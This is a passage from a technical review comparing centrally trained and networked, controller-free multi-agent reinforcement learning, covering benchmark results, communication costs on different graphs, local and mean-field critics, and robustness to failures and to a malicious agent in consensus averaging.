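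Shaik and colleagues count it as an advantage that their agents communicate while acting, and it is one for a team with reliable links. But agents trained by a controller can also communicate. The researchers cite several such methods, including one in which agents learn when to communicate while a central critic trains them, but they didn't include any in the comparison. The results therefore show that communicating agents trained without a controller can match non-communicating agents trained with one.

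The method also needs a team reward, which the environment supplied to every agent in the experiments. If the rewards were private, the agents would first have to average them. Shaik and colleagues suggest consensus averaging, which would require extra messages and leave some error in the team reward.

### Learning a team value without a view of the state

*Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison. Its agents see only part of the environment, receive private rewards, exchange messages only between training episodes and act without communicating. These conditions are much harder than those for the 2018 actor-critic.

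Varela and colleagues argue that averaging the critics' parameters, as in the 2018 method, doesn't produce a team value when agents have different views or use neural networks. Averaging two networks' parameters generally doesn't average their outputs, and the two agents would feed different observations into the result anyway. Their method, DNA-MARL, averages the estimates themselves. For every time step in a batch, agent $i$ computes a target from its own reward and its own next observation,

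$$y_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(o_i').$$

The agents then run several rounds of consensus averaging on these targets over links that change randomly. Each agent trains its critic towards the averaged target $\bar y$ and uses $\bar y - V_i(o_i)$ as the advantage of its action.

Suppose three agents have targets of 6, 0 and 3, and agent 2's critic predicted 2. Using only its own target, agent 2 would compute an advantage of 0 − 2 = −2 and make its action less likely. With the averaged target of 3, its advantage is 3 − 2 = +1, so it makes the action more likely. The action may have helped a teammate without earning agent 2 any reward.

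Neighbours also occasionally average the parameters of their critics and policies. This imitates the common CTDE practice of training one network on all the agents' experience. Averaging requires the agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions, so a team of drones and trucks would have to skip this step.

Varela and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect fruit that may be too heavy for one agent. Each agent sees only two squares in each direction and earns a reward only for fruit it helps to load. The second benchmark, the particle world, is the simulator behind the landmark task, which is called Spread. They used Spread, Adversary, in which two agents keep an opponent away from a target, and Tag, in which three slow agents chase a faster one. They narrowed the agents' views and made the rewards private.

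The main comparison used four versions of the same basic actor-critic. These are the average returns over ten random seeds, where higher is better:

| Task | CTDE | DNA-MARL | 2018 networked method | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
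| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

In Varela and colleagues' significance test, DNA-MARL differed from the CTDE method only on the easy foraging task. The older networked method did worse than independent learning on all three foraging tasks, so exchanging messages doesn't guarantee better performance. The researchers also removed parts of DNA-MARL one at a time and found that averaging the targets made a clear difference on Tag and a smaller one on hard foraging.

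This is the best evidence in recent work that a network of peers can replace a controller during training. But it comes from teams of two to four agents, and the result didn't fully hold when agents learned from a replay buffer. In that setting, a version of DNA-MARL based on $Q$ values scored 15.77 on Tag, about the same as independent learning (15.54) and a third less than VDN (23.27). Independent learning had the highest average return on Adversary and Spread.

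The independent agents in these tests received only their private rewards, while the CTDE agents received the team's reward. As with MATRPO, the tests lack a useful baseline in which independent agents average their rewards with their neighbours' but are otherwise unchanged.

### Networked MADDPG

MADDPG's critic needs every agent's observations and policies. Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, a course project at ETH Zürich, replaced this information with guesses. Each agent's policy network outputs an action for every member of the team from its own observation alone. The agent takes its own action and uses the others as stand-ins for its teammates' next actions when it trains its critic. Each agent has its own replay buffer, which holds its own observations and rewards, but also the actions that all the agents took.

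These guesses can be incompatible. Robots 1 and 2 may each plan to take the left landmark and assume that the other will go right. To make the plans compatible, Bolliger and colleagues tried two ways of sharing critics. In the "hard" version, neighbours average their critics' parameters. In the "soft" version, each agent is penalised if its critic's parameters differ from its neighbours'.

On the landmark task, they compared both versions with the original MADDPG and with decentralised agents that shared no critics:

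- With 2 and 3 agents, MADDPG reached the best final scores.
- With 4 and 5 agents, all the methods ended up about level, and MADDPG took longer to get there.
- With 10 agents, MADDPG and the hard version were unstable, and the other two were stable. MADDPG was improving towards the end, but the researchers couldn't afford a longer run or a repeat.

The ties at 4 and 5 agents mean little because, when the researchers watched the trained teams, they found effective policies only with 2 and 3 agents, where the controller helped.

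Decentralised agents that shared critics did no better than those that shared nothing. One possible reason is that the agents shared very little. In each round, an agent gave its neighbours' critics a combined weight of 0.001. Raising this to 0.05 slowed learning and made the hard version unstable with three agents. Each robot also observes nearly the full state, so it has little need for the others' observations. Bolliger and colleagues propose applying their ideas to stronger algorithms such as MAPPO, which would be a more informative test.

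### How good is independent learning?

The simplest alternative to a controller is no communication. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO, whose critics see only local observations, matched or beat leading CTDE methods on several hard StarCraft maps, even though those methods use the global state during training. When they gave IPPO's critics the global state, the agents did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

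They trace much of IPPO's success to clipping. Without it, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and a lower learning rate didn't fix this. They suggest that clipping reduces the moving-target problem.

A 2021 comparison by Zawalski and colleagues did not reproduce the size of IPPO's lead over MAPPO that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had reported. The table shows the win rates from both papers. Zawalski and colleagues followed Yu and colleagues for MAPPO and IPPO, and added their own CTDE method, MA-Trace.

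| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | MA-Trace, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 91 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 85 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| 27m_vs_30m | – | – | 69 | 94 | 99 |

On corridor, MAPPO lost every game in an earlier study and won every game in a later one, although it was equally centralised in both. Implementation and tuning probably explain most of this change, but the studies may also have used different versions of the game. Across the 14 maps in the 2021 comparison, MAPPO and IPPO tied on six, and MAPPO led by one to four points on seven. On the remaining map, 27m_vs_30m, which has the most agents, MAPPO led by 25 points.

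Later work reports similar results. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says that IPPO and MAPPO typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, though MAPPO can do better if the critic's inputs are selected by hand. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, reports that both methods did well in most scenarios and that IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them.

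Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used the usual form of IPPO, in which agents share networks, and this counts as CTDE. Their result is about what information a critic needs, and it doesn't show that agents can train on separate machines. Every agent in their tests also received the team's reward. Independent learners did noticeably worse in the tests by Li and He and by Varela and colleagues, where rewards were private.

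Tests of MA-Trace, which reuses slightly outdated experience by weighting it with capped likelihood ratios, suggest how agents perform without sharing. When Zawalski and colleagues gave each agent a critic that saw only that agent's observation, MA-Trace learned much more slowly and failed to reach good performance. When they instead gave each agent its own policy network, it learned faster on some easy maps but failed completely on the hardest. A team with no controller would face both restrictions at once.

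Independent learning is also known to struggle in tasks that penalise failed attempts to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, and the team loses 2 points if one tries alone. Suppose a catch earns 10 points and a teammate joins in one time out of ten. An attempt then earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average, so each hunter learns to stop trying, which makes success even rarer. The average is positive only if teammates join in more than one time in six. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues confirmed that IPPO can fail this way, but so can many CTDE methods that combine per-agent values. They suggest that StarCraft avoids the problem because a battle unfolds over many steps, which turns one difficult joint decision into a series of easier ones.

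### Do the benchmarks test coordination?

Independent learning may also do well because a benchmark is undemanding. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 popular scenarios with IPPO and MAPPO agents that shared no parameters, tuning the settings for each scenario and using ten seeds. To test whether hidden information mattered, they trained agents with and without memory, since remembering past observations should help an agent work out what it can't currently see.

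Memory improved returns in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. It helped in all three particle-world tasks and all 12 StarCraft-like battles, but in none of the 16 layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game in which agents share a kitchen. Tessera and colleagues didn't run MAPPO on the first version of Overcooked because every agent in it sees everything, so a central critic would have had no extra information to use. A tie between centralised and independent training in such a game doesn't show whether pooling observations is useful.

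A task can be hard even when memory gives agents no advantage. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, memory gave no significant advantage because neither algorithm learned to use it well. The particle world was the only benchmark in which every scenario required memory and showed all the forms of coordination that Tessera and colleagues measured. The landmark task is therefore a better test than its simplicity suggests, which adds some weight to the results of Varela and colleagues.

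### What a fair comparison would need

The first requirement is equal information while acting. Four teams would be enough to separate the effect of the controller from the effect of messages:

| | Silent while acting | Messages while acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller trains the agents** | MAPPO | DG-MAPPO's networks, trained centrally |
| **Agents train themselves** | DNA-MARL | DG-MAPPO |

Each column compares training with and without a controller. DG-MAPPO's published results compare the top left cell with the bottom right, which differ both in whether there is a controller and in the factor that separates the columns. The teams in a column should also receive the same reward information, or the comparison should count the messages needed to share it.

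All the methods need the same tuning effort, training budget and simulator version. MAPPO's rise from 0 to 100% on corridor is larger than any effect of centralisation in these studies, so copying baseline scores can easily change the result. Researchers should also check that the score reflects the goal. On one StarCraft map, MA-Trace won no games because its agents had learned to keep their opponents alive. The agents earned a reward each time they damaged their opponents' shields, which recharge.

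Reliably detecting a difference of a few percentage points in win rate requires training with many random seeds. Yu and colleagues measured each win rate over 32 games, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for a team with a true win rate of 90%. They took the median of ten measurements, which reduced this noise but not the variation between training runs. That variation gave MAPPO a standard deviation of 19 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Ten seeds with confidence intervals, as Varela and colleagues used, are a reasonable minimum.

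A comparison should also limit messages, both in training and in use, and report the returns at several limits. DG-MAPPO's tests with fewer hops are a good start. The limits should cover delay as well as volume, because a team that needs 25 rounds of messages before it can move may be too slow for its task even if each message is tiny.

Finally, the agents should run on separate machines. Varela and colleagues describe their published code as a serial implementation of a distributed algorithm, so one program runs all the agents in turn. In such a program, every message arrives intact and on time, and no agent has to wait for a slower one. The program can also accidentally give agents access to shared data, for example by rescaling all their rewards by a common average. On separate machines, the agents would have only the information the network delivered.

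## Which approach copes better with more agents?

The results so far come from teams of fewer than 30 agents, but critics of the central controller usually have hundreds or thousands in mind. They say that training with a controller doesn't scale and that networked training does. The word "scalability" runs together four costs:

- the number of joint actions
- the size of the critic's input
- the traffic at the busiest machine
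- the number of message rounds that the agents need before they can move on

Removing the controller usually leaves the busiest machine with less traffic to handle in each communication round, but the agents need more rounds. This change does not directly affect the joint actions or the critic's input.

### Joint actions

If each agent has five actions, a team of 3 has 125 joint actions and a team of 12 has about 244 million. A learner that keeps a table needs one value for every joint action in every state. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this growth a major impediment for traffic control and robot swarms.

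Few current methods keep such a table. With separate policies, 12 agents need only five probabilities each for a given situation, or 60 in total, and each agent samples its own action. MADDPG's critic takes all 12 actions as input, but it only has to evaluate the recorded combination, not the other 244 million. VDN sums the agents' individual values, so it can find the best joint action by checking 60 values. Interchangeable agents can also share one policy network, which doesn't have to grow with the team.

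These methods all work with or without a controller. Zhang and colleagues, who argued early against the controller in 2018, handle the exponential growth in joint actions with parametrised functions such as neural networks, not with their communication graph. In a 2019 review, Zhang and colleagues say that decentralisation can "partially address" the problem of scale. The number of joint actions is therefore a reason to avoid value tables and fully centralised control, but it isn't enough by itself to rule out CTDE.

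These shortcuts can fail because a sum of the agents' individual values can't represent every set of payoffs, and separate policies can settle on a poor optimum. A larger team also has more combinations of actions to explore, even if no program lists them all.

### The critic's input

If each agent contributes 20 numbers for its observation and 5 for its action, a MADDPG critic has 250 inputs in a team of 10 and 2,500 in a team of 100. MADDPG trains one critic per agent, so a team ten times as large has a hundred times as many critic inputs in total. Networked training doesn't avoid this growth, because the critics in the 2018 networked actor-critic also take in the global state and the joint action.

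*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) introduces MADDPG-K, which keeps the controller but reduces computation by giving each critic data from only the K closest agents. In the example above, a critic that receives five agents' data has 125 inputs, whether the team has 10 members or 1,000. The program still has to measure the distance between every pair of agents, or 4,950 distances for a team of 100, but this takes little computation compared with running large neural networks. In particle-world tasks, MADDPG-K performed as well as MADDPG or better, and its running time grew more slowly. However, distance is a crude guide to relevance, because a faraway robot heading for the same landmark may matter more than a close one that isn't.

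*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) says that CTDE is usually limited to a few dozen agents and that CTDE methods need retraining whenever the team's size changes. These limits are a fair description of methods with critics like MADDPG's, but not of CTDE in general. For example, *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MAPPO as a baseline for teams of 2 to 128 agents that have to reach targets on a grid.

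### One hub or many neighbours

*Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) compares three ways to combine information from $n$ machines. A hub exchanges one message with each machine, so its traffic grows in proportion to $n$, and it becomes a bottleneck if its bandwidth doesn't grow too. If every machine sends to every other, the total traffic grows with $n^2$. Machines that communicate only with a few neighbours have a constant load per round, but information takes longer to spread.

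A ring shows how much longer. Let each agent give a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. The most stubborn disagreement is a single wave around the ring, with one half of the agents above the average and the other half below it. Neighbours then hold nearly equal values, so averaging changes little. Each round multiplies the height of the wave by

$$\lambda = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi/n)}{3}.$$

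With 10 agents, each round multiplies the disagreement by 0.873, so 34 rounds cut it a hundredfold. With 100 agents, the factor is 0.9987, and the same cut takes about 3,500 rounds. For $n$ agents, it takes about $0.35n^2$ rounds.

Better-connected graphs need far fewer rounds. According to *Distributed and Stochastic Optimization Methods with Gradient Compression and Local Steps* (2021), the time grows with $n^2$ on a ring but only with $n$ on a grid whose opposite edges join up, and it doesn't grow at all if everyone is linked. *Expander graphs* have few links per agent, but no large group of agents is poorly connected to the rest. Chow, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Expander Graph and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Optimization*, found them near-optimal for total communication. The following figures apply the ring calculation to other graphs of 100 agents, with equal weights throughout:

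| Graph | Neighbours per agent | Rounds for a hundredfold cut | Messages sent by the busiest machine | Messages in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | The hub only | One round trip, exact | 100 | 200 |
| Ring | 2 | 3,500 | 7,000 | 700,000 |
| Grid with joined edges | 4 | 58 | 232 | 23,200 |
| Very good expander | 4 | 41 | 164 | 16,400 |
| Everyone linked | 99 | 1, exact | 99 | 9,900 |

On the ring, each agent exchanges messages with only two others, but it sends 70 times as many messages as the hub. The expander does much better and would need only about 41 rounds with 100,000 agents, but it requires links between distant agents. A data centre can provide these links, but robots with short-range radios can usually reach only nearby robots. The teams with the strongest reason to avoid a controller therefore often have to use the slowest graphs.

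A system without a controller may also send far more messages than a ring would. Pi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication in Network Management*, classify 16 systems as fully distributed. In nine of them, agents send messages to all the others instead of only to neighbours. MATRPO uses a ring, but its 12 agents would still send about ten times as many numbers as a controller would need.

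### Learning before the agents agree

The table makes networked training look worse than it usually is, because most learning algorithms don't wait for close agreement. In the 2018 actor-critic algorithm, agents average once per learning step and then continue. In each step, an agent on a ring sends two messages, while a hub serving 100 agents sends 100.

In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on up to 112 graphics processors (GPUs), with each machine averaging its copy of the network with its neighbours' copies once per step. When the connections between machines had low bandwidth or long delays, this decentralised method was up to ten times faster than well-optimised centralised training. In theory, both methods need about the same total computation.

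This was ordinary machine learning, not training of interacting agents, and the theory guarantees equal progress per step only after enough steps. How many steps are enough depends on the graph. For a ring, the number in Lian and colleagues' formula grows with $n^9$ if all the machines draw on the same data and with $n^{13}$ if their data differ. Doubling the number of machines therefore multiplies it by about 500 or 8,000. The $n^{13}$ case is the relevant one for a team of agents, because their data differ, though learning may catch up much sooner than this worst-case bound.

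There are also options other than one overloaded hub or slow averaging. Suppose 100 agents share a critic's parameters, sending the whole critic takes 10 milliseconds, and each message has a delay of 1 millisecond.

- **One hub.** By the formula in *BlueFog* (2021), which presents software for decentralised training, the hub needs $100 \times (10 + 1)$ milliseconds, or 1.1 seconds, for an exact average.
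- **Neighbours on a ring.** By the formula in *Distributed Learning Systems with First-order Methods* (2021), one round takes 22 milliseconds. The 3,500 rounds for a hundredfold cut would take 77 seconds.
- **AllReduce.** The agents split the critic into 100 pieces and pass running totals around the ring until everyone has the exact average. This takes 198 short steps and about 0.22 seconds.

AllReduce is exact and fast and needs no hub, but every machine must take its turn, which suits a data centre better than a group of moving robots. A controller spread over many servers, with each server averaging one part of the critic, would take the same 0.22 seconds, so its operator can remove most of the bottleneck without giving up central training.

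### Critics that see only nearby agents

In many large systems, distant agents have little effect on each other. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) presents an algorithm that relies on this. Its model has the structure described earlier, in which distant agents affect an agent only through a chain of neighbours. Each agent's policy and reward depend only on its own part of the system.

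Let $Q_i$ be the expected return from agent $i$'s own rewards. The *decay condition* says that agents more than $k$ links away can change this value only slightly:

$$\big|Q_i(\text{near},\text{far}) - Q_i(\text{near},\text{far}')\big| \le c\,\rho^{k+1}.$$

"Near" means the states and actions of all agents within $k$ links, and "far" and "far′" are any two possible sets of states and actions for the remaining agents. This gives the earlier error bound, $c\rho^{k+1}$ with $\rho$ below 1, for critics that ignore the far agents.

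With discounted rewards, the condition always holds in this model. A disturbance travels one link per time step, so a change $k+1$ links away can't affect agent $i$'s reward for the first $k+1$ steps. The discount has by then reduced every reward by a factor of at least $\gamma^{k+1}$. If no reward exceeds $\bar r$, everything that the disturbance can still affect is worth at most

$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}.$$

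So $\rho$ is at most $\gamma$. This guarantee is useful only for short-sighted agents. With $\gamma = 0.7$, critics that use information from up to 12 links away have an error below 1% of the largest possible return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same accuracy takes 458 links, and a line of 100 agents has only 99 links. For far-sighted agents, the effect of the starting point on each agent's local situation must also fade quickly. If this effect shrinks by a factor $\mu$ per step, $\rho$ falls to $\gamma\mu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mu = 0.7$, about 12 links are again enough to make $\rho^{k+1}$ smaller than 1%.

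The algorithm repeatedly has the agents act with fixed policies for a while, as each one uses its own reward to update a table of values for the states and actions within $k$ links. Each agent then adds up the estimates of all the agents within $k$ links, since its actions affect their rewards too, and adjusts its policy to raise that sum. Qu, Wierman and Li prove that the policies approach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, with a remaining error proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. As in the other proofs, this point may be a poor local optimum.

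How much this saves depends on the graph. Suppose each agent has two states and two actions, giving four combinations per agent. On a line with $k = 2$, each table covers at most 5 agents and has at most 1,024 entries, whether the line has 8 agents or 8,000. On a square grid with the same $k$, a table covers up to 13 agents and can have about 67 million entries. If every agent is linked to every other, even $k = 1$ covers the whole team, so the table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

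Qu, Wierman and Li tested the method on a line of 8 agents and a grid of 36 wireless users. On the line, the gap to the best possible return shrank exponentially as the critics used information from more distant agents, up to about four links away. Beyond that the gap stopped shrinking, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of training larger tables. The wireless users did better than a benchmark that transmits at random with tuned probabilities. Both tests used $\gamma = 0.7$, which discounts a reward ten steps ahead to 3% of its value. The evidence that this method scales therefore comes much more from the proof than from the experiments.

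Later work shows how easily the guarantee weakens:

- **Policies that look further.** If agents also react to their neighbours' states, disturbances travel two links per step. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) shows that the guaranteed $\rho$ then rises from $\gamma$ to $\sqrt\gamma$, for example from 0.7 to 0.84.
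- **Graphs that branch.** If each agent has three neighbours, the number of agents at a given distance can double with every extra link. Their combined influence then fades only if each agent's influence more than halves per link.
- **No discounting.** When the team maximises its long-run average reward, decay is no longer automatic. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves it for systems in which agents affect each other weakly enough. If a pumping station's own state and those of its two neighbours can each shift the probabilities of its next state by up to 0.3, the total of 0.9 is below 1 and the guarantee holds. At 0.35 each, it doesn't.

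These are worst-case conditions over all policies. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) instead gives a test for the agents' current policies. Each agent can compute it locally to decide whether $k$ links are enough.

Local critics suit networked training because each agent needs messages only from nearby agents. Qu, Wierman and Li note that agents must still communicate beyond their direct neighbours, which may be unrealistic in some applications. A central controller can also train local critics, as in MADDPG-K, which uses a cruder definition of "nearby".

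### Replacing individuals with a distribution

Mean-field methods ignore which agent is where and track only the share of agents in each situation. If 1,000 identical robots are spread over four zones of a warehouse, the number of ways to place them individually has 603 digits. A mean-field critic receives only four fractions, such as 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and would still receive four if there were a million robots.

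The shortcut also reduces the data needed for training. The error of an estimate based on $M$ sampled agents shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, whatever the size of the full team. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) tested this in a battle game with 10,000 agents, using a method that learns from recorded experience. Performance levelled off once training used 100 of the agents, and 200 gave no significant improvement.

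Averaging over the whole team requires the agents to be interchangeable, however. Vo and Lin (2025), in *Q-MARL*, give the example of a task in which one agent knows the goal and has to tell the others. An average hides the agent that matters most. Networked methods can keep the agents' identities. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the two approaches, using critics that receive the distribution of agents over nearby states only.

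Mean-field methods also don't settle whether a central controller is better. Benjamin and Abate, for instance, used them in both their networked and centralised versions.

### A measured bottleneck

The best measurement of an overloaded controller comes from *DISTFLOW* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train one language model at a time across many GPUs. The machines all belong to one owner and are not agents in a shared environment, but they have the overload problem that critics describe, because in common software one program sends out all the data and collects all the results.

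Wang and colleagues compared verl, which works this way, with their own system DistFlow, which lets the machines store and exchange data directly. They broke down the time for one training step on 32 GPUs:

| Seconds per step | verl | DistFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Sending data out from the controller | 83.2 | – |
| Splitting data, collecting and joining results | 18.4 | – |
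| Storing and fetching data | – | 10.4 |
| Other | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **192.3** | **91.9** |

The computing time was almost the same, so all the time saved came from handling data differently. The controller's overhead grew in proportion to the number of GPUs and the amount of data. In the main tests, DistFlow processed 1.09 to 2.62 times as much text per second as verl. It kept more than 90% of its efficiency as the cluster grew to 512 GPUs, while verl ran out of memory in the same test.

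This is strong evidence that one machine can become a bottleneck, but it doesn't favour networked training over CTDE. DistFlow's machines still train a single model together, and its learning curves closely matched verl's. Much of the gain came from avoiding unnecessary transfers. In a test on four machines with the largest batches, caching and other improvements made training 1.58 times as fast as the baseline. Replacing one central data store with several raised this to 1.69 times. Using several stores would probably help more on a bigger cluster.

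### Training small, running large

Claims about thousands of agents often refer to the number running a policy, not the number used to train it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) used at most 140 agents to train a policy for moving through a maze of obstacles, then ran it with up to 20,000. With 16,000 agents, the policy had higher throughput than the methods it was compared with. On crowded maps, many agents chose conflicting moves that the collision rules cancelled, and letting those agents choose again helped.

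*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) trained maintenance agents on a 52-node railway network and used them on a 1,016-node one. They did better than copies of an agent trained on a single node because they had learned to group nearby repairs. The paper calls direct training on the large network intractable, citing the number of joint actions and the simulation time. The simulation time is the more convincing reason, since CTDE doesn't have to list the joint actions.

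*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* scales to the most agents. It trains one policy for each of two types of building, which took 27 minutes in total, and uses these two policies for 7 to 1,000 buildings. The buildings then exchange messages to agree on a common price for a shared limit. This works because one building's actions don't directly change another's state.

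Some teams do train at full size. *SCoUT* (2026) trained teams of 100 to fight each other in a grid battle.

| Task | Agents in training | Agents in the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Grid battle (SCoUT) | 100 per side | 100 per side |
| Reaching targets on a grid (MAPPO baseline) | 128 | 128 |
| Building control | One policy per type | 1,000 |
| Railway maintenance | 52 | 1,016 |
| Battle from recorded data | 100 sampled | 10,000 |
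| Path finding | 140 | 20,000 |

Training on a small team weakens the objection about load, because a central controller that can handle training for 140 agents may be enough for a fleet of 20,000. This approach depends on the large system behaving like many copies of the small one. A power grid may not behave that way if a fault that stays local among 50 nodes can spread through 1,000. The approach also doesn't help if the agents have to keep learning after deployment, because all 20,000 are then producing new data.

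## Does removing the centre protect training from failures and attacks?

Training failures matter most for agents that keep learning after deployment. In the few experiments on the subject, networked training copes well with missed updates and broken links, but the central controller it is compared with has no backup. Malicious agents are a much bigger problem. In the networked actor-critic of 2018, a single agent that ignores its neighbours can determine what the whole team learns.

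### Copying the best policies

Benjamin and Abate's agents share complete policies and copy the good ones, instead of averaging critics. The main experiments have 250 interchangeable agents on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. In every iteration, each agent does the following:

1. It collects 500 steps of experience, estimates its $Q$ values from them and updates its policy.
2. It follows the new policy for 100 steps. The discounted reward it earns is the policy's score, $\sigma$.
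3. It broadcasts the policy and the score to all agents within range.
4. It chooses between its own policy and those it has received, picking policy $j$ with probability
$$\frac{e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_k/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, an agent choosing between policies with scores of 4, 5 and 6 picks the best one 67% of the time and the worst one 9% of the time. With a lower $\tau$, it picks the best one almost every time. Benjamin and Abate start with a low $\tau$ and raise it during training, because a high score late in training may be luck.

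In the centralised version, one arbitrary agent does the learning, and the whole team gets its update, good or bad. The networked agents make 250 attempts and spread the better ones. A controller could also collect all the scores and send out the best policy, but the experiments don't include one.

### Missed updates, newcomers and broken links

Benjamin and Abate tested the effects of failed updates and a growing team in two games. In the clustering game, agents earn more on crowded squares. In the target game, they must agree on one of four corners to meet in. In a later paper, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, Benjamin and Abate tested the effects of broken links in these two games and in four others that reward agents for spreading out.

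| Test | Agents | Trials | Networked agents against the central learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner's update fails half the time | 250 | 10 | Significantly better at clustering; much faster for long periods in the target game |
| 200 agents join a team of 50 | 250 at the end | 10 | Similar or better at clustering; with the longest range, no disturbance in the target game, where the central learner took a long time to recover |
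| Each link fails 90% of the time | 500 | 5 | Faster at clustering, where the two had been level with working links |

In the first test, each update has an even chance of failing in each iteration. If the central learner's update fails, no agent improves in that iteration, but an agent with four neighbours misses out only if all five updates fail, which happens 3% of the time. Most of the networked versions had roughly matched the central learner at clustering when no updates failed, so the failures did widen the gap. But the test doesn't cover a machine that stays down, because each failure lasts for only one iteration.

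Newcomers benefit from copying because they can adopt a trained policy at once. New independent agents have to start from nothing, and in the target game their arrival also set back the agents already there. The central learner's slow recovery is harder to explain, since it sends its policy to every agent in every iteration.

The test with broken links is less severe than it sounds, because the communication graph was dense. Even the shortest range covers about 100 squares in the middle of the 20-by-20 grid. If the agents were evenly spread, an agent there would have more than 100 others within range, and about a dozen of its links would still work. On a ring, where each agent has only two links, the same failure rate would leave 81% of agents with no working link in a given round.

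Networked agents performed nearly as well with broken links as with working ones. The main exception was a game in which agents form a ring, where the agents with the shortest range did worse with broken links. Several groups with longer ranges did better, probably because less copying kept their policies more varied. The comparison with the central learner is less informative in the four games that reward spreading out, because it hardly improved in them even when every link worked. Its poor results with broken links therefore don't show how much the broken links harmed training.

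### A controller with a backup

A fairer comparison would be with a controller whose operator has prepared for failure. The least demanding preparation is to save regular copies of the training data, called *checkpoints*, so that a crash loses only the work done since the last copy.

If saving takes $c$ seconds and crashes come $M$ seconds apart on average, saving every $T$ seconds wastes about

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

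of the training time, leaving aside the restart itself. This is smallest at $T = \sqrt{2cM}$. With a 10-second save and one crash a day, the operator should save every 22 minutes and would lose about 1.5% of the training time.

Standby servers can keep training running during a long breakdown, which checkpoints can't. In Benjamin and Abate's first test, five copies of the central learner that failed independently would all miss an update 3% of the time, the same figure as for an agent with four neighbours. Servers that must agree on one current version usually need a majority to be working, so a group of three can survive one crash. If each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are down together about 0.03% of the time. A power cut that hits all three would raise that figure, so operators put them in different buildings.

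If the agents have good links to backup servers, those servers therefore solve most of the problem of crashes. They are of little use to a robot that can reach only its neighbours, for example because it is behind a hill. They also don't protect the team from false data, because every server would compute the same bad update from it.

### One agent that never listens

The danger to networked training is easiest to see in the earlier example of three agents on a line with rewards of 9, 0 and 3. If all three average honestly, they all reach 4. Suppose instead that agent 3 sends 30 in every round and ignores what it receives, while agents 1 and 2 follow the usual rule.

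| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 30 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 16.33 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 18.22 | 30 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 25.5 | 30 |
| Limit | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each honest agent moves towards its neighbours, and agent 3 never moves, so the agents can agree only on 30. The rewards of 9 and 0 have no effect on the result. In the mixing matrix, agent 3 now gives itself a weight of 1. The rows still sum to 1, but the columns no longer do, and mixing preserved the true average only because the columns summed to 1.

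A controller that averaged the same three reports would get 13, which is also wrong, but agent 3 would have to report 81 to bring the average to 30. In the network, it only has to keep sending 30. It can also do damage by accident, because if its program freezes and keeps sending its true reward of 3, the others end up at 3.

In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved that the same thing happens to critics. They used discounted rewards and studied the second of the 2018 algorithms, in which agents average their critics and their models of the team's reward. The malicious agent $j$ trains its critic and reward model on its own reward $r^j$, which it may have invented. It sends both to its neighbours but skips the averaging step.

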